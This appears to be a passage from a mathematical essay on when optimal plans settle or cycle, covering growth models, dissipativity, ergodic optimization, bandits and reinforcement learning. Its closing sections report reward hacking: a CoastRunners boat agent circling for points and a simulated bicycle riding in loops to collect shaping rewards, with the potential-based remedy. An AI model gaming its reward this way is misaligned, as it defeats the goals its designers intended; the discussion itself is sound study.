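Here too the stock lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/3, a planner who starts at either end moves the stock back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, and the utility alternates between 34 and −4. The planner settles when γ is above 3/7.

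These economies are more complex than Grüne's company, where more capital today always leads to more capital tomorrow. But an economy that produces a single good can also cycle if people choose how much to work. Sorger (2015) shows in *Cycles and chaos in the one-sector growth model with elastic labor supply* that two-period cycles are then possible at every discount factor between 0 and 1. So a high discount factor alone doesn't guarantee that the economy will settle into a steady state.

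### Almost any rule can be a best policy

Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, showed more generally how to construct an optimal growth problem whose best policy is any given twice differentiable rule for turning today's stock into tomorrow's, provided γ is small enough.

One such rule is the *logistic map*, h(k) = 4k(1 − k), a standard example of chaos. Starting stocks of 0.300 and 0.301 become about 0.04 and 0.62 after ten steps. From almost every starting stock, the path never settles or repeats. Yet a planner who follows this rule has a stationary policy, uses no randomness, and maximizes a discounted sum. Premise 4 rules out such a path only in finite worlds.

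*Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization* (Mitra and Sorger, 1999) shows that every *Lipschitz continuous* rule can be a best policy if the planner is impatient enough. A rule has Lipschitz constant L if it never stretches the gap between two stocks by more than a factor of L, and for such a rule any γ below 1/L² is low enough. The slope of the logistic map reaches 4, so a γ below 1/16 is enough.

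The square comes from comparing curvatures. Suppose we want h to be the best rule and the value of a stock to be V(k) = 2k − k²/2. Bellman's equation then fixes the utility of each move that the rule makes:

U(k, h(k)) = V(k) − γV(h(k)).

It remains to find a concave U with these values that makes every other move worse. Draw a plane through each of these points, with slope V′(k) in today's stock and −γV′(h(k)) in tomorrow's. If no plane passes below any of the other points, we can let U be the height of the lowest plane at each move. This U is concave, and V curves downward, so any departure from the rule loses more than it gains. For two stocks j and k, the condition on the planes works out to

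γ(h(j) − h(k))² ≤ (j − k)².

If h stretches gaps by at most L, this holds whenever γL² is at most 1.

The same reasoning gives a bound for three-period cycles, which matter because a continuous rule with such a cycle also has cycles of every other period, along with irregular paths. Suppose a rule takes the lowest of three stocks to the middle one, the middle one to the highest, and the highest back to the lowest. Call the lower gap p and the upper gap q. The rule stretches p to q, and q to p + q, so L must be at least q/p and at least (p + q)/q. The larger of these ratios is smallest when they are equal, at about 1.618, the golden ratio. So L is at least 1.618, and 1/L² is at most about 0.382. Mitra, and separately Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano, proved in 1996 that this bound is exact. With a strictly concave utility, a best path can be a three-period cycle only if γ is below 0.382, and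 for any γ below that value some economy has one.

Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Complicated Dynamics and Parametric Restrictions in the Robinson-Solow-Srinivasan (RSS) Model*, reach similar numbers in an economy where the earlier theorems do not apply. Workers there make either consumption goods or machines, and the machines wear out. If γ is below 1/3, some combination of labour costs and wear gives a best path that cycles every three periods. No combination does so if γ is 1/2 or higher. The cycle also requires that making a machine take less than a third of the labour needed to produce one unit of the consumption good, and this limit is exact. They summarize their findings on discounting as "period three implies heavy discounting".

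How heavy this discounting is depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, γ = 0.382 means that next year's utility counts for little more than a third as much as this year's, which few planners would accept. If a period is thirty years, the same γ corresponds to a discount rate of about 3.3% a year. So a planner with ordinary impatience could have irregular best plans if capital took a generation to turn over, though the economy would also need the right technology and tastes. A planner as patient as Ramsey wanted would not have irregular best plans in any economy with strictly concave utility.

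### A test for when standing still is best

Control engineers running a plant face the same question of whether to hold it at its best steady state or keep it moving. Their test, called *strict dissipativity*, uses a *storage function*, which gives each state a number, or potential, that works like stored energy. Each move's adjusted value is its reward plus the potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves. The system passes if some choice of potentials, bounded from below, gives every move away from the best steady state a strictly lower adjusted value than staying there.

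The Garden world passes with potentials of 0 for the Garden, −0.2 for the Summit and −4.6 for the Valley.

| Move | Reward | Reward with potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Garden to Garden | 6 | 6 |
| Garden to Summit | 6 | 5.8 |
| Summit to Valley | 10 | 5.6 |
| Valley to Summit | 1 | 5.4 |
| Valley to Garden | 1 | 5.6 |

Along a path, the potential gained on entering a state cancels when the agent leaves, so only the potentials of the first and last states affect the total. An agent that starts in the Garden therefore collects at most 6n + 4.6 in n steps, minus 0.2 for every move other than staying put. It could get 6n by never moving, so a best plan includes at most 4.6/0.2 = 23 such moves, whatever the horizon. The true number is much smaller, but the turnpike property requires only a bound that doesn't grow with n.

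*Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (Müller, 2019) gives the general version of this proof for long-run averages. Dividing the total by n makes the leftover potentials vanish as n grows, so no path has a higher long-run average than the steady state. However, the test does not involve γ, and an agent with γ below 0.8 still leaves the Garden.

In an economy, the potentials are prices. For Grüne's company, a price of about 0.23 per unit of capital works. The owner then maximizes log(5k^0.34 − k′) + 0.23(k′ − k), which is greatest when the stock stays at 2.23. Economists had used prices in the same way to prove turnpike theorems. Grüne notes that such a price always exists if the dynamics are linear and the cost is strictly convex (equivalently, the reward is strictly concave), although capital must stay within limits to keep its total value bounded.

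Those limits can matter. In another of Grüne's examples, a quantity doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it, and the penalty is the square of the correction. If the quantity must stay between −2 and 2, the best plan holds it near 0 most of the time. Without that limit, the best plan is to do nothing and let the quantity grow toward infinity, so the turnpike property no longer holds.

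The test and the turnpike property are nearly equivalent. Strict dissipativity implies the turnpike property if the system can reach the steady state at a bounded loss. If the system can also be steered freely near that state, a turnpike for all nearly best plans, not only the best ones, implies strict dissipativity. Grüne reports this for systems that move in steps. *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues, 2015) proves related results for systems that change continuously. In particular, if there is a turnpike at a steady state, no other way of running the system has a better long-run average.

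Müller also describes systems that fail the ordinary, non-strict test. If engineers can steer such a system freely enough near its best steady state, they can construct a cycle with a strictly better average. The same kind of test, with the cycle's average in place of the steady reward, can then confirm that a particular cycle is best. When the Valley is worth 4, for example, circling averages 7. Potentials of 0 for the Summit, −3 for the Valley and −0.5 for the Garden make both moves on the cycle worth exactly 7 and every other move worth less.

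Some plants keep changing for a different reason. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) discusses the heating and cooling of buildings, where the best settings follow the cycle of day and night. The rules there change with the hour, so premise 2 fails unless the state includes the time of day. If the state does include it, the system cannot stay in one state, because the time of day always changes.

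They also mention power generation using kites, where a cycle can be best even in a constant wind. In one design, a kite pulls a rope off a drum on the ground, which turns a generator. Suppose the kite pulls with a force of 10 kilonewtons while the rope runs out at 2 metres per second for 100 seconds, producing 20 kilowatts. The operator then turns the kite so that it pulls with only 1 kilonewton, and winds the 200 metres of rope back in at 8 metres per second. This takes 25 seconds and uses 8 kilowatts. Ignoring other losses, the kite yields 1,800 kilojoules every 125 seconds, an average of 14.4 kilowatts. At any fixed rope length the drum doesn't turn, so the best steady state produces nothing. Replacing the cycle with its average doesn't preserve the output, because power is force times speed, which isn't a concave function of the two, and the average speed over a cycle is zero.

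## A chaotic system: the best average usually lies on a repeating path

The best plan for the planner who followed the logistic map never settled or repeated, but only a very impatient planner would choose it. It is less clear whether an agent that cares only about its long-run average could also have an irregular best path. With infinitely many states, a path need not return to a state it has visited, and in a *chaotic* system almost every path is irregular.

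*Ergodic optimization* studies this question. Mathematicians choose a map (a rule that takes each state to the next), assign a reward to every state and look for the path with the highest long-run average reward. The model problem in Jenkinson's survey *Ergodic optimization in dynamical systems* (2017) uses the *doubling map*, x → 2x mod 1. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 goes to 0.6 and 0.6 goes to 0.2. The numbers 0 and 1 count as the same point, so the states form a circle.

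In binary, the map deletes the first digit after the point, so a path enters a cycle only if it starts at a fraction. The digits of almost every number look like coin tosses, so almost every path wanders over the whole circle forever. The long-run average reward along such a path is the reward's average over the circle, which is 0 for the rewards used below.

### An agent that writes digits

The doubling map leaves no choices after the starting state, but running it backwards turns it into a control problem. Two states lead to any given x, x/2 and (x + 1)/2, and we can let an agent at x move to either. In binary, each move writes a 0 or a 1 in front of the digits of x, so the agent's state records its past choices, and the latest ones affect its value most. The best long-run average is the same in both directions, because the averages of cycles come as close to it as we like, and a cycle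 contains the same states in either direction.

Grant explains in *Finding optimal orbits of chaotic systems* (2005) that a chaotic system contains many unstable cycles, and that small corrections are enough to keep it near one of them. An engineer who knows which cycle performs best can therefore keep the system near it.

Suppose first that the reward is cos 2πx, which is 1 at x = 0 and falls to −1 at x = 1/2. The agent should write 0 every time, which halves x at each step, so x approaches 0. Since 0 is a fixed point and the best state on the circle, the future is flat, as in premise 5.

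Now let the reward be sin 2πx, which peaks at x = 1/4. The agent cannot stay there, because the only state it can hold is 0, where the reward is 0. If it keeps halving, it drifts towards 0 and its rewards shrink. To get back to states with high rewards, it has to write a 1, which takes it into the half of the circle where rewards are negative. The loss is smallest when x is close to 0, since (x + 1)/2 is then just above 1/2. The agent must therefore choose how many 0s to write between one 1 and the next.

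| Digits the agent repeats | States on the cycle | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0 |
| 001 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 0.441 |
| 0001 | 1/15, 2/15, 4/15, 8/15 | 0.484 |
| 00001 | 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31, 16/31 | 0.444 |

The four-step cycle has the highest average reward of all possible paths, not just these four. The agent visits the states 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 in that order, with rewards of about −0.21, 0.99, 0.74 and 0.41. A cycle with one fewer 0 would make the agent lose more each time it wrote a 1, and a cycle with one more 0 would add a step at a state close to 0, where the reward is small.

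A stationary policy reaches this average from any start. One such policy halves x if it is at least 0.1 and otherwise moves to (x + 1)/2. From 0.3 it leads to 0.15, 0.075, 0.538, 0.269, 0.134, 0.067 and 0.534. Every four steps divide the distance to the cycle by 16, so the path approaches the cycle but never reaches it.

Premise 3 holds here more generally. Suppose the reward f is Lipschitz, so its slope is bounded. Grant proves that there are then a number M and a Lipschitz function G for which

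max{f(x/2) + G(x/2), f((x + 1)/2) + G((x + 1)/2)} = G(x) + M

at every x. This is Bellman's equation without a discount, except that the agent gives up M at every step to keep the values finite. G plays the same role as the potentials that certified the best steady state in the planned economy, and for the same reason no path has a long-run average above M. An agent that always takes the larger option achieves this average, and its choice depends only on x.

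### Moving the peak

Premise 4, that a stationary policy ends in a cycle, is the only premise whose proof no longer works. To see how often its conclusion still holds, we can move the peak of the reward around the circle. The reward cos 2π(x − ω) peaks at ω, so ω = 0 gives the cosine and ω = 1/4 gives the sine.

Thierry Bousch solved this family completely in 2000. For every ω, the best path stays within half of the circle, and the agent spaces its 1s as evenly as possible. The 1s are spaced this way in the patterns 0001, 001 and 0001001 but not in 0011, so the cycle 1/5, 2/5, 4/5, 3/5 is never best.

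Bousch's result also makes it possible to calculate where each cycle is best. A cycle stops being best at the point where the agent could gain by adding or dropping a single digit at very long intervals. For the four shortest periods this gives:

| Digits the agent repeats | Positions of the peak for which this is best | Share of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | within 0.150 of 0 | 29.9% |
| 01 | 0.420 to 0.580 | 16.0% |
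| 001 (or 011) | 0.279 to 0.367 (or 0.633 to 0.721) | 17.6% |
| 0001 (or 0111) | 0.217 to 0.266 (or 0.734 to 0.783) | 9.9% |

A cycle of at most four steps is best for just over 73% of positions, and longer cycles are best for narrower ranges in the gaps. The future is flat for only about 30% of positions. For most of the others, the agent keeps moving for the same reason as in the original Garden world, where it couldn't stay on the Summit.

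At some positions ω, the best path never repeats. A repeating pattern of digits has a whole number of 1s in each period, so its share of 1s is rational. Bousch showed that every share between 0 and 1 is best for some ω, including irrational shares such as 1/√5, which no repeating pattern can have. An agent at such an ω follows a stationary policy but never enters a cycle. Each irrational share is best at exactly one ω, however, and Ding, Li and Zhang report in *On the prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (2023) that these positions together have length zero and fractal dimension zero, so an ω picked at random would give a cycle with probability 1.

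### Hunt and Ott's experiments

Brian Hunt and Edward Ott had found the same pattern by computer in 1996, in this family and in other chaotic systems. For many positions of the peak, they compared the average rewards on every cycle of the doubling map with up to 24 steps, about a million cycles in all. They concluded in *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems* that a cycle with a low period typically gives the best average.

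Hunt and Ott (1996), in *Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems Occur at Low Period*, described this for a reward that depends on a parameter, such as ω. The share of parameter values whose best cycle has p or more steps falls exponentially as p grows, and the values with no best cycle typically have total length zero. They conjectured that something similar holds for chaotic systems and smooth rewards in general.

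Searching only among cycles can't prove that the best path is a cycle, since a longer cycle or an irregular path might do slightly better. Grant's later calculations reduce this worry. She approximated the function G on a grid, which gives an upper limit on what any path can average, and then ran the doubling map backwards, choosing the better of the two possible previous states at each step. She tested 10,000 positions of the peak, and in 99.82% of cases her method found a cycle with the same average as the search up to 24 steps. Her upper and lower limits on the best average were never more than about 0.00003 apart. The disagreements occurred near values of ω where the best cycle changes, and they disappeared when she used a finer grid.

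She got similar results for a reward with several humps and for the *tent map*, another standard chaotic system. For the logistic map, the best cycle had at most four steps at all 10,000 positions. This map gave an impatient planner an endlessly irregular best plan, but its best path is a short cycle when an agent chooses the starting point and cares about the long-run average of these rewards.

### Why long cycles tend to lose

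In a finite world, we could cut any long path into simple cycles wherever it revisited a state, and one of the pieces was always at least as good as the whole. A path on the circle may never visit the same state twice, but a long cycle must pass very close to some of its earlier states, and we can cut it there.

The seven-step cycle 0001001, for example, passes through 17/127 and 18/127. If we cut it at these two states and join the ends of each part, we get two shorter cycles, 0001 and 001. With the sine reward, the original cycle averages 0.471, while 0001 averages 0.484 and 001 averages 0.441, so the agent does better by repeating 0001.

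But closing the gaps moves the states slightly, so the long cycle can have a higher average than either piece. If the reward peaks at 0.27 instead of 0.25, the long cycle averages 0.467, against 0.465 for 0001 and 0.458 for 001. The advantage is small because the two states are close together and the reward changes smoothly. A longer cycle passes even closer to itself, so its advantage over its pieces is even smaller. This argument is rough, but it suggests why long cycles would be best only for narrow ranges of rewards.

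Hao, Koval and Li (2026) base a proof on a version of this idea in *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures*. If certain patterns of digits appear more often in one half of a long cycle than in the other, a small random change to the reward will probably make one half noticeably better. The agent could then close that half into a separate cycle and improve its average. A long cycle can therefore remain the best only if its patterns are spread very evenly, and they show by counting that very few long cycles are that even. Cycles that nearly repeat themselves, and the shortest cycles, need separate arguments.

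### What "typical" means

Mathematicians have made the conjecture precise in two ways. The first is topological, and Gonzalo Contreras proved it in 2016 for *expanding* maps, which push nearby points apart by at least a fixed factor. His theorem, as stated in *Joint typical periodic optimization* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), is that the Lipschitz rewards whose only best path is a cycle include a set that is *open and dense* among all Lipschitz rewards.

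A set of rewards is dense if an arbitrarily small change can bring any reward into the set. It is open if, for every reward in the set, all sufficiently similar rewards are in it too. Two Lipschitz rewards are similar if both their values and their slopes differ little. In the theorem, the set is open because of *locking*, which means that the same cycle remains the only best path under every small enough change to the reward. The ranges in the second table show this in one dimension. If the peak is at 0.25, moving it by 0.01 in either direction changes the average but leaves 0001 as the best cycle.

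A simple way to create locking is to find a cycle whose average reward is nearly the best, then penalize the agent for leaving it by subtracting from each state's reward a small multiple of that state's distance from the cycle. The hard part is finding a cycle so close to the best that a small penalty is enough for this to work.

This theorem is more useful here than a statement about exact rewards, because nobody could specify the value of every state exactly, and a locked cycle remains best despite small errors.

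An open and dense set can still be small. We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an interval around each, making the first interval 0.005 long and each later one half as long as the one before. Every number between 0 and 1 has some of these intervals arbitrarily close to it, but their total length is at most 0.01, so a number picked at random from that range has at most a 1% chance of being in one.

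The second version, like Hunt and Ott's original conjecture, is about probability. It needs a substitute for "almost every" because the space of Lipschitz rewards has infinitely many dimensions and no natural notion of volume. A property is *prevalent* if there is one way of making random changes that, from any starting reward, produces a reward with the property with probability 1. With finitely many parameters, this is equivalent to the exceptions having volume zero.

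This version took longer to prove, and the note *Contreras theorem following Huang et al* (2019) describes it as still open. Ding and colleagues proved it for sequences of 0s and 1s, but only for rewards in which the influence of distant digits shrinks faster than exponentially. *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2025) proves it for smooth rewards on expanding maps of the circle, including the doubling map.

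Hao, Koval and Li then proved that locking is prevalent among all Lipschitz rewards for *subshifts of finite type*. In these systems a state is an endless sequence of symbols, and a finite list of forbidden words limits which symbols can follow each other. For example, an agent might be forbidden to write two 1s in a row. The influence of distant symbols on the reward now only has to shrink exponentially, which is the usual assumption.

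So there is good reason to expect the best path in these systems to be a cycle. This doesn't prove it for any particular reward, since someone could choose an exceptional one. The expectation would apply to an agent whose rewards weren't specially matched to the dynamics of its world.

### How long the cycle can be

None of these theorems limits the length of the best cycle. Even the doubling map has no limit, because Bousch's evenly spaced patterns include cycles of every period, and each is best for some range of ω. *Maximizing Families and Typical Periodic Optimization for Almost Additive Sequences* (Zhang, Chen and Zhou, 2026) constructs another system in which a typical reward has a best cycle but the periods have no upper limit.

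An agent that considers only short cycles may also have to raise its limit on cycle length a lot to get close to the best average. Collier and Morris found a reward for which the best average on cycles of fewer than p steps approaches the overall maximum unusually slowly as p grows. The evidence that short cycles generally do well therefore still comes mostly from experiments like Hunt and Ott's.

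The Lorenz equations, a simple model of a fluid heated from below, provide contrary evidence from a system that changes continuously. In *Comment on "Optimal Periodic Orbits of Chaotic Systems"*, Zoldi and Greenside looked for the cycle that carries the most heat on average. The shortest cycles carried less heat than the typical chaotic path, and the highest averages occurred on longer cycles.

*Growth and performance of the periodic orbits of a nonlinear driven oscillator* (2020) discusses a likely reason. A chaotic flow can contain unstable steady states as well as cycles, and the best average often occurs at a steady state. Long cycles can come close to the maximum by spending a long time where the reward is high.

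Yang, Hunt and Ott (2000) extended the conjecture to continuous time. According to Hao, Huang and colleagues, that paper found that for many rewards, no low-period cycle is best at the standard settings of the Lorenz equations, but low-period cycles are typically best again if the settings vary along with the reward. Hao, Huang and colleagues prove a related result for the maps x → βx mod 1 on an interval. For some values of β, cycles are not typically best, but they are best for an open and dense set of pairs of β and reward. Varying both the system and the reward may be more relevant to physical systems, because their laws and measurements both involve small uncertainties.

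### Where the best path need not repeat

The claim that the best path is typically a cycle fails for some other systems. In *Typical periodic optimization for dynamical systems*, Huang, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) first extend Contreras's theorem to every *sofic* shift, a larger class of symbol systems in which a device with finitely many internal states can check whether a sequence is allowed. One example requires an even number of 0s between each 1 and the next. No finite list of forbidden words can express this rule, because the gap between two 1s can be arbitrarily long.

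They then build systems in which the theorem fails. One construction can start from the *Morse sequence*, which begins with 0 and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with the 0s and 1s swapped, giving 01, then 0110, then 01101001 and so on. The sequence never settles into a repeating pattern. The construction then adds a third symbol, 2, that may appear only between certain blocks taken from this sequence. Without a 2, the agent can only follow paths like the Morse sequence, so every cycle must contain a 2.

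With a suitable penalty on 2s, the best path never uses one and therefore never repeats. Cycles with longer and longer blocks between the 2s come as close as we like to the best average, but none reaches it. Huang and colleagues show that the lengths of the allowed blocks can be chosen so that this remains true after any sufficiently small change to the reward. An agent in such a world would still follow a non-repeating path after such a change, just as agents elsewhere would still follow a cycle.

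Whether the best path is typically a cycle also depends on how smoothly the reward varies. Gao and colleagues note that if rewards only have to be continuous, the typical best path visits every region of the system and is not a cycle. Two continuous rewards count as similar if their values are close everywhere, whatever their slopes, so an arbitrarily small change can add very steep ripples. These ripples can give a path that keeps visiting new places a slightly higher average reward than any cycle. The best path is typically a cycle only if small differences between states are assumed to make proportionally small differences to their rewards.

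## Slot machines and a racing boat: agents that learn what to repeat

The agents discussed so far know what every state is worth and where every action leads. An agent that has to learn this has a reason to try actions that a fully informed agent would ignore, so its future might be more varied, at least for a while.

The standard model of learning what to repeat is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with fixed but unknown chances of paying out, and plays one of them each day. Each play may pay out, and also gives information about that machine. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem wore out so many Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as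 intellectual sabotage.

### Beliefs as part of the state

The machines never change, so a description of the room alone gives only one state, and a stationary policy based on it would play the same machine every day, however badly it paid. The state therefore has to include what the gambler knows. For two machines that either pay or don't, Jacko uses four counts, the successes and failures on each machine. Together with the gambler's initial opinion of the machines, these counts determine the chance that the next play pays. They form an *enlarged state*, which includes a record of the past.

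For a discounting gambler, some best policy is stationary in this enlarged state, so it can ignore the order in which the wins and losses came. But the pigeonhole argument behind premise 4 no longer works, because every play raises one of the counts and the enlarged state never repeats. If the gambler ends up playing one machine forever, there must be another reason.

### Two bad days

Suppose an old machine pays exactly 3 a day. A new machine is equally likely to be good or a dud. A good one pays 10 on half of all days, at random, so it averages 5. A dud never pays. A single payout proves that the new machine is good, and the gambler then plays it forever. After n days of play without a payout, the chance that it is good falls to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

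Call this chance p. If the gambler tries the new machine once more and goes back to the old one for good if it fails, the expected gain over never trying again is

5p − 3 + (p/2) × 2γ/(1 − γ).

The first two terms are today's expected payout minus the 3 that the gambler gives up. The last term is the chance of a payout times the value of getting 5 instead of 3 on every later day. With γ = 0.9 the gain is 14p − 3, which is positive if p is above 0.214. At the start p is 1/2, and it falls to 1/3 after one failure and 1/5 after two. So the gambler tries the new machine twice and stops if it fails both times. Planning a longer series of trials wouldn't help, because each further failure makes the next trial worth less.

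The gambler never goes back to the new machine, because playing the old one gives no information about it. The gambler's beliefs stay the same, so a policy that depends only on beliefs makes the same choice again. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes this point about every such policy when one machine is known and the other is unknown. In the terms used for the Garden world, the belief "one chance in five" is a state the gambler can hold.

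If the new machine is good, it still fails twice in a row with probability 1/4. The gambler then abandons it and collects 3 a day forever instead of 5, even under the best possible policy. Michael Rothschild published this kind of result in 1974 for a seller who has to learn which price earns the most.

A more patient gambler makes the mistake less often. With γ = 0.99, the gambler gives up after six failures and abandons a good machine one time in 64. With γ = 0.999, the gambler gives up after nine failures and abandons a good machine one time in 512. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, prove that for a broad class of initial beliefs, the average loss per period approaches zero as patience grows, whatever the machines are really like.

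Their theorem needs that restriction on beliefs. In one of their examples, machines A and B can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent is 90% sure that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays nothing, and it spreads the other 10% over all the possibilities. In fact A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. The agent can test its pessimistic theory without giving up expected reward, by playing A and waiting for it to pay something other than 1/2. A never does, and each payment of 1/2 makes the agent more confident in the theory. It therefore plays A forever, at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

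Fudenberg and He also describe a city where commuters choose between two roads. The first has a known delay of 1/2. The second has a delay of 1 with a probability equal to the share of commuters on it, and no delay otherwise. New commuters expect a delay on the second road three times out of four. If their discount factor is below 1/3, they all take the first road forever, even though the second road would have no delay because it is empty.

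### The Gittins index

With several unfamiliar machines, the number of possible enlarged states grows quickly. John Gittins found that the gambler can still judge each machine separately if the machines are independent and don't change when nobody plays them. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one.

They illustrate it with boxes that cost 1 each to open. The agent may open any number but keeps the contents of only one. An open box holds 10. One closed box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, and another holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The *Gittins index* of a closed box is the value of a prize in hand that would leave the agent indifferent between stopping with that prize and opening the box. The first closed box has an index of 12, because a 1/2 chance of gaining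 2 is worth 1, the cost of opening it. The second has an index of 13, because a 1/5 chance of gaining 5 is also worth 1.

The best policy is to keep opening the box with the highest index until the prize in hand beats every remaining index. Here the agent should start with the riskier box, even though its contents are worth less on average, because that order gives an expected total of 11.4 rather than 11.3.

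For the gambler's new machine, the index is the sure daily payment that would be exactly as good as trying it. With γ = 0.9 it falls with each failure:

| Failures so far | Chance that the machine is good | Expected payout today | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1.00 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.56 | 2.04 |

The gambler stops when the index drops below 3. The new machine's expected payout is below 3 from the start, so the first two tries are worthwhile only because of what the gambler might learn.

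Jacko cites Frank Kelly's description of a best policy for a very patient gambler with two unknown machines. The gambler begins by gathering information, always playing the machine with fewer failures, then gradually moves away from that rule, and finally plays the same machine every time.

### Does a rational agent ever stop exploring?

This fits Yudkowsky's claim that most maximizers would explore only as far as efficiency required. In his example, a machine that wanted only paperclips would at first put a lot of resources into looking for better ways to make them, then search less as further discoveries yielded less. He considers the objection that every rational agent must explore as well as exploit, and so will sometimes get bored with exploiting. He replies that human boredom is one way of exploring, and not the most efficient one.

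The example of the gambler with two machines supports Yudkowsky, but two machines are soon explored. Suppose the gambler has an endless row of new machines instead. Each shows its average payout on the first play, and the averages are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A gambler who already has a machine that pays m loses m − 5 on average by trying a new one for a day, and raises the average payout on every later day by (10 − m)²/20. With γ = 0.9, the gambler should stop at the first machine that pays at least 7.6, which takes about four tries on average. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 9.1, which takes about 11 tries. The gambler stops exploring even though untried machines remain, because as m rises, the average improvement from another trial shrinks and the average loss grows.

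The objection holds in some other worlds. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that someone replaces the new machine with a fresh one, which is again equally likely to be good or a dud. While a gambler who has given up on the new machine plays the old one, the chance that the new one is good rises gradually from 1/5 towards 1/2. Near 1/2 another trial is clearly worthwhile, so a best plan can't leave the new machine alone forever.

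Exploration can also continue if discoveries build on each other. Suppose a factory that puts a share x of its resources into research for a day raises its output by 5√x per cent from then on, so that using all of them gives 5% and using a quarter gives 2.5%. Doubling the size of the factory doubles both the output it gives up for research and the output it gains, so the best share is the same every day, however much the factory has already discovered. With γ = 0.9, that share is a little under 6%. This factory never stops looking for new methods, but it may well go on making the same paperclips, because its research gives it no reason to vary anything that it can't improve.

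An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward also has to keep exploring, even in the original example. If the gambler gave up on the new machine after any fixed number of failures, there would be some chance of missing a good machine forever, which would lower the expected average. If the gambler kept playing only the new machine, a dud would bring the average down to 0. The gambler can avoid both problems by trying the new machine until it pays, but only as rarely as the trips from the Garden that left the long-run average unchanged, because a good machine will still eventually pay with probability 1.

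This plan is an exception to premise 3 if the state is only what the gambler believes about the new machine. The gambler sometimes has to act differently while holding the same beliefs, so a deterministic policy that depends only on beliefs can't achieve the best average. The proof for long-run averages doesn't apply here because it covered finite worlds, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Adding the number of days played to the state makes the plan stationary again, because the gambler's choice can then depend on the day as well as on beliefs.

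Exploring forever and stopping may also be worth nearly the same to a discounting agent. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, show that some nearly optimal policy always lets the agent learn everything its data could reveal, and that other nearly optimal policies behave very differently in the long run. A slight preference for learning could therefore determine whether such an agent ever stops exploring.

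An agent may even keep switching machines when it has nothing to learn. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) models an agent that minds losses more than it enjoys gains, and with positive probability this agent keeps switching forever. But it doesn't value its future as a plain sum of rewards, so premise 1 fails.

### The boat and the bicycle

These gamblers calculate their best policy in advance. In *reinforcement learning*, a program instead tries actions, receives rewards and gradually does more of whatever earned them. Some programs trained this way have ended up in loops.

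The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI trained an agent to maximize the score, assuming that a high score would go with a fast race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

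The boat had to circle because each target takes time to come back, much as the agent in the Garden world couldn't stay on the Summit. DeepMind (2020) describes circling as the optimal policy for these rewards. OpenAI showed only that circling scores more than is possible by finishing the course normally, so a better loop might exist.

A simulated bicycle had done something similar 18 years earlier. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

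### Bonuses that make no circle profitable

*Shaping rewards* are extra rewards that guide a learner towards a goal. In slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) shows how shaping can go wrong. Five places lie in a row, and the last is the goal. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100 and ends the task. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal before the last one.

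A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1 each time. Without discounting, another round trip before finishing is always better. With discounting, an agent next to the goal compares 100 now with −1 + 2γ + 100γ², the value of stepping back, returning and then finishing. The detour is better if γ is above about 0.995, so an agent that patient never finishes. With a lower γ, the agent goes straight to the goal.

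The remedy is to charge 3 for every step back. A round trip then costs 2, as it did before the designer added any bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this by giving each state s a potential Φ(s) and paying a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. In Klassen's example the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the bonuses along an endless path from s₀ add up to

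(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because the later potentials cancel, as they did in the test for whether a planned economy should stand still. The total depends only on where the path starts. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and whichever was best without the bonuses is still best with them.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that any other kind of bonus may lead the agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the world.

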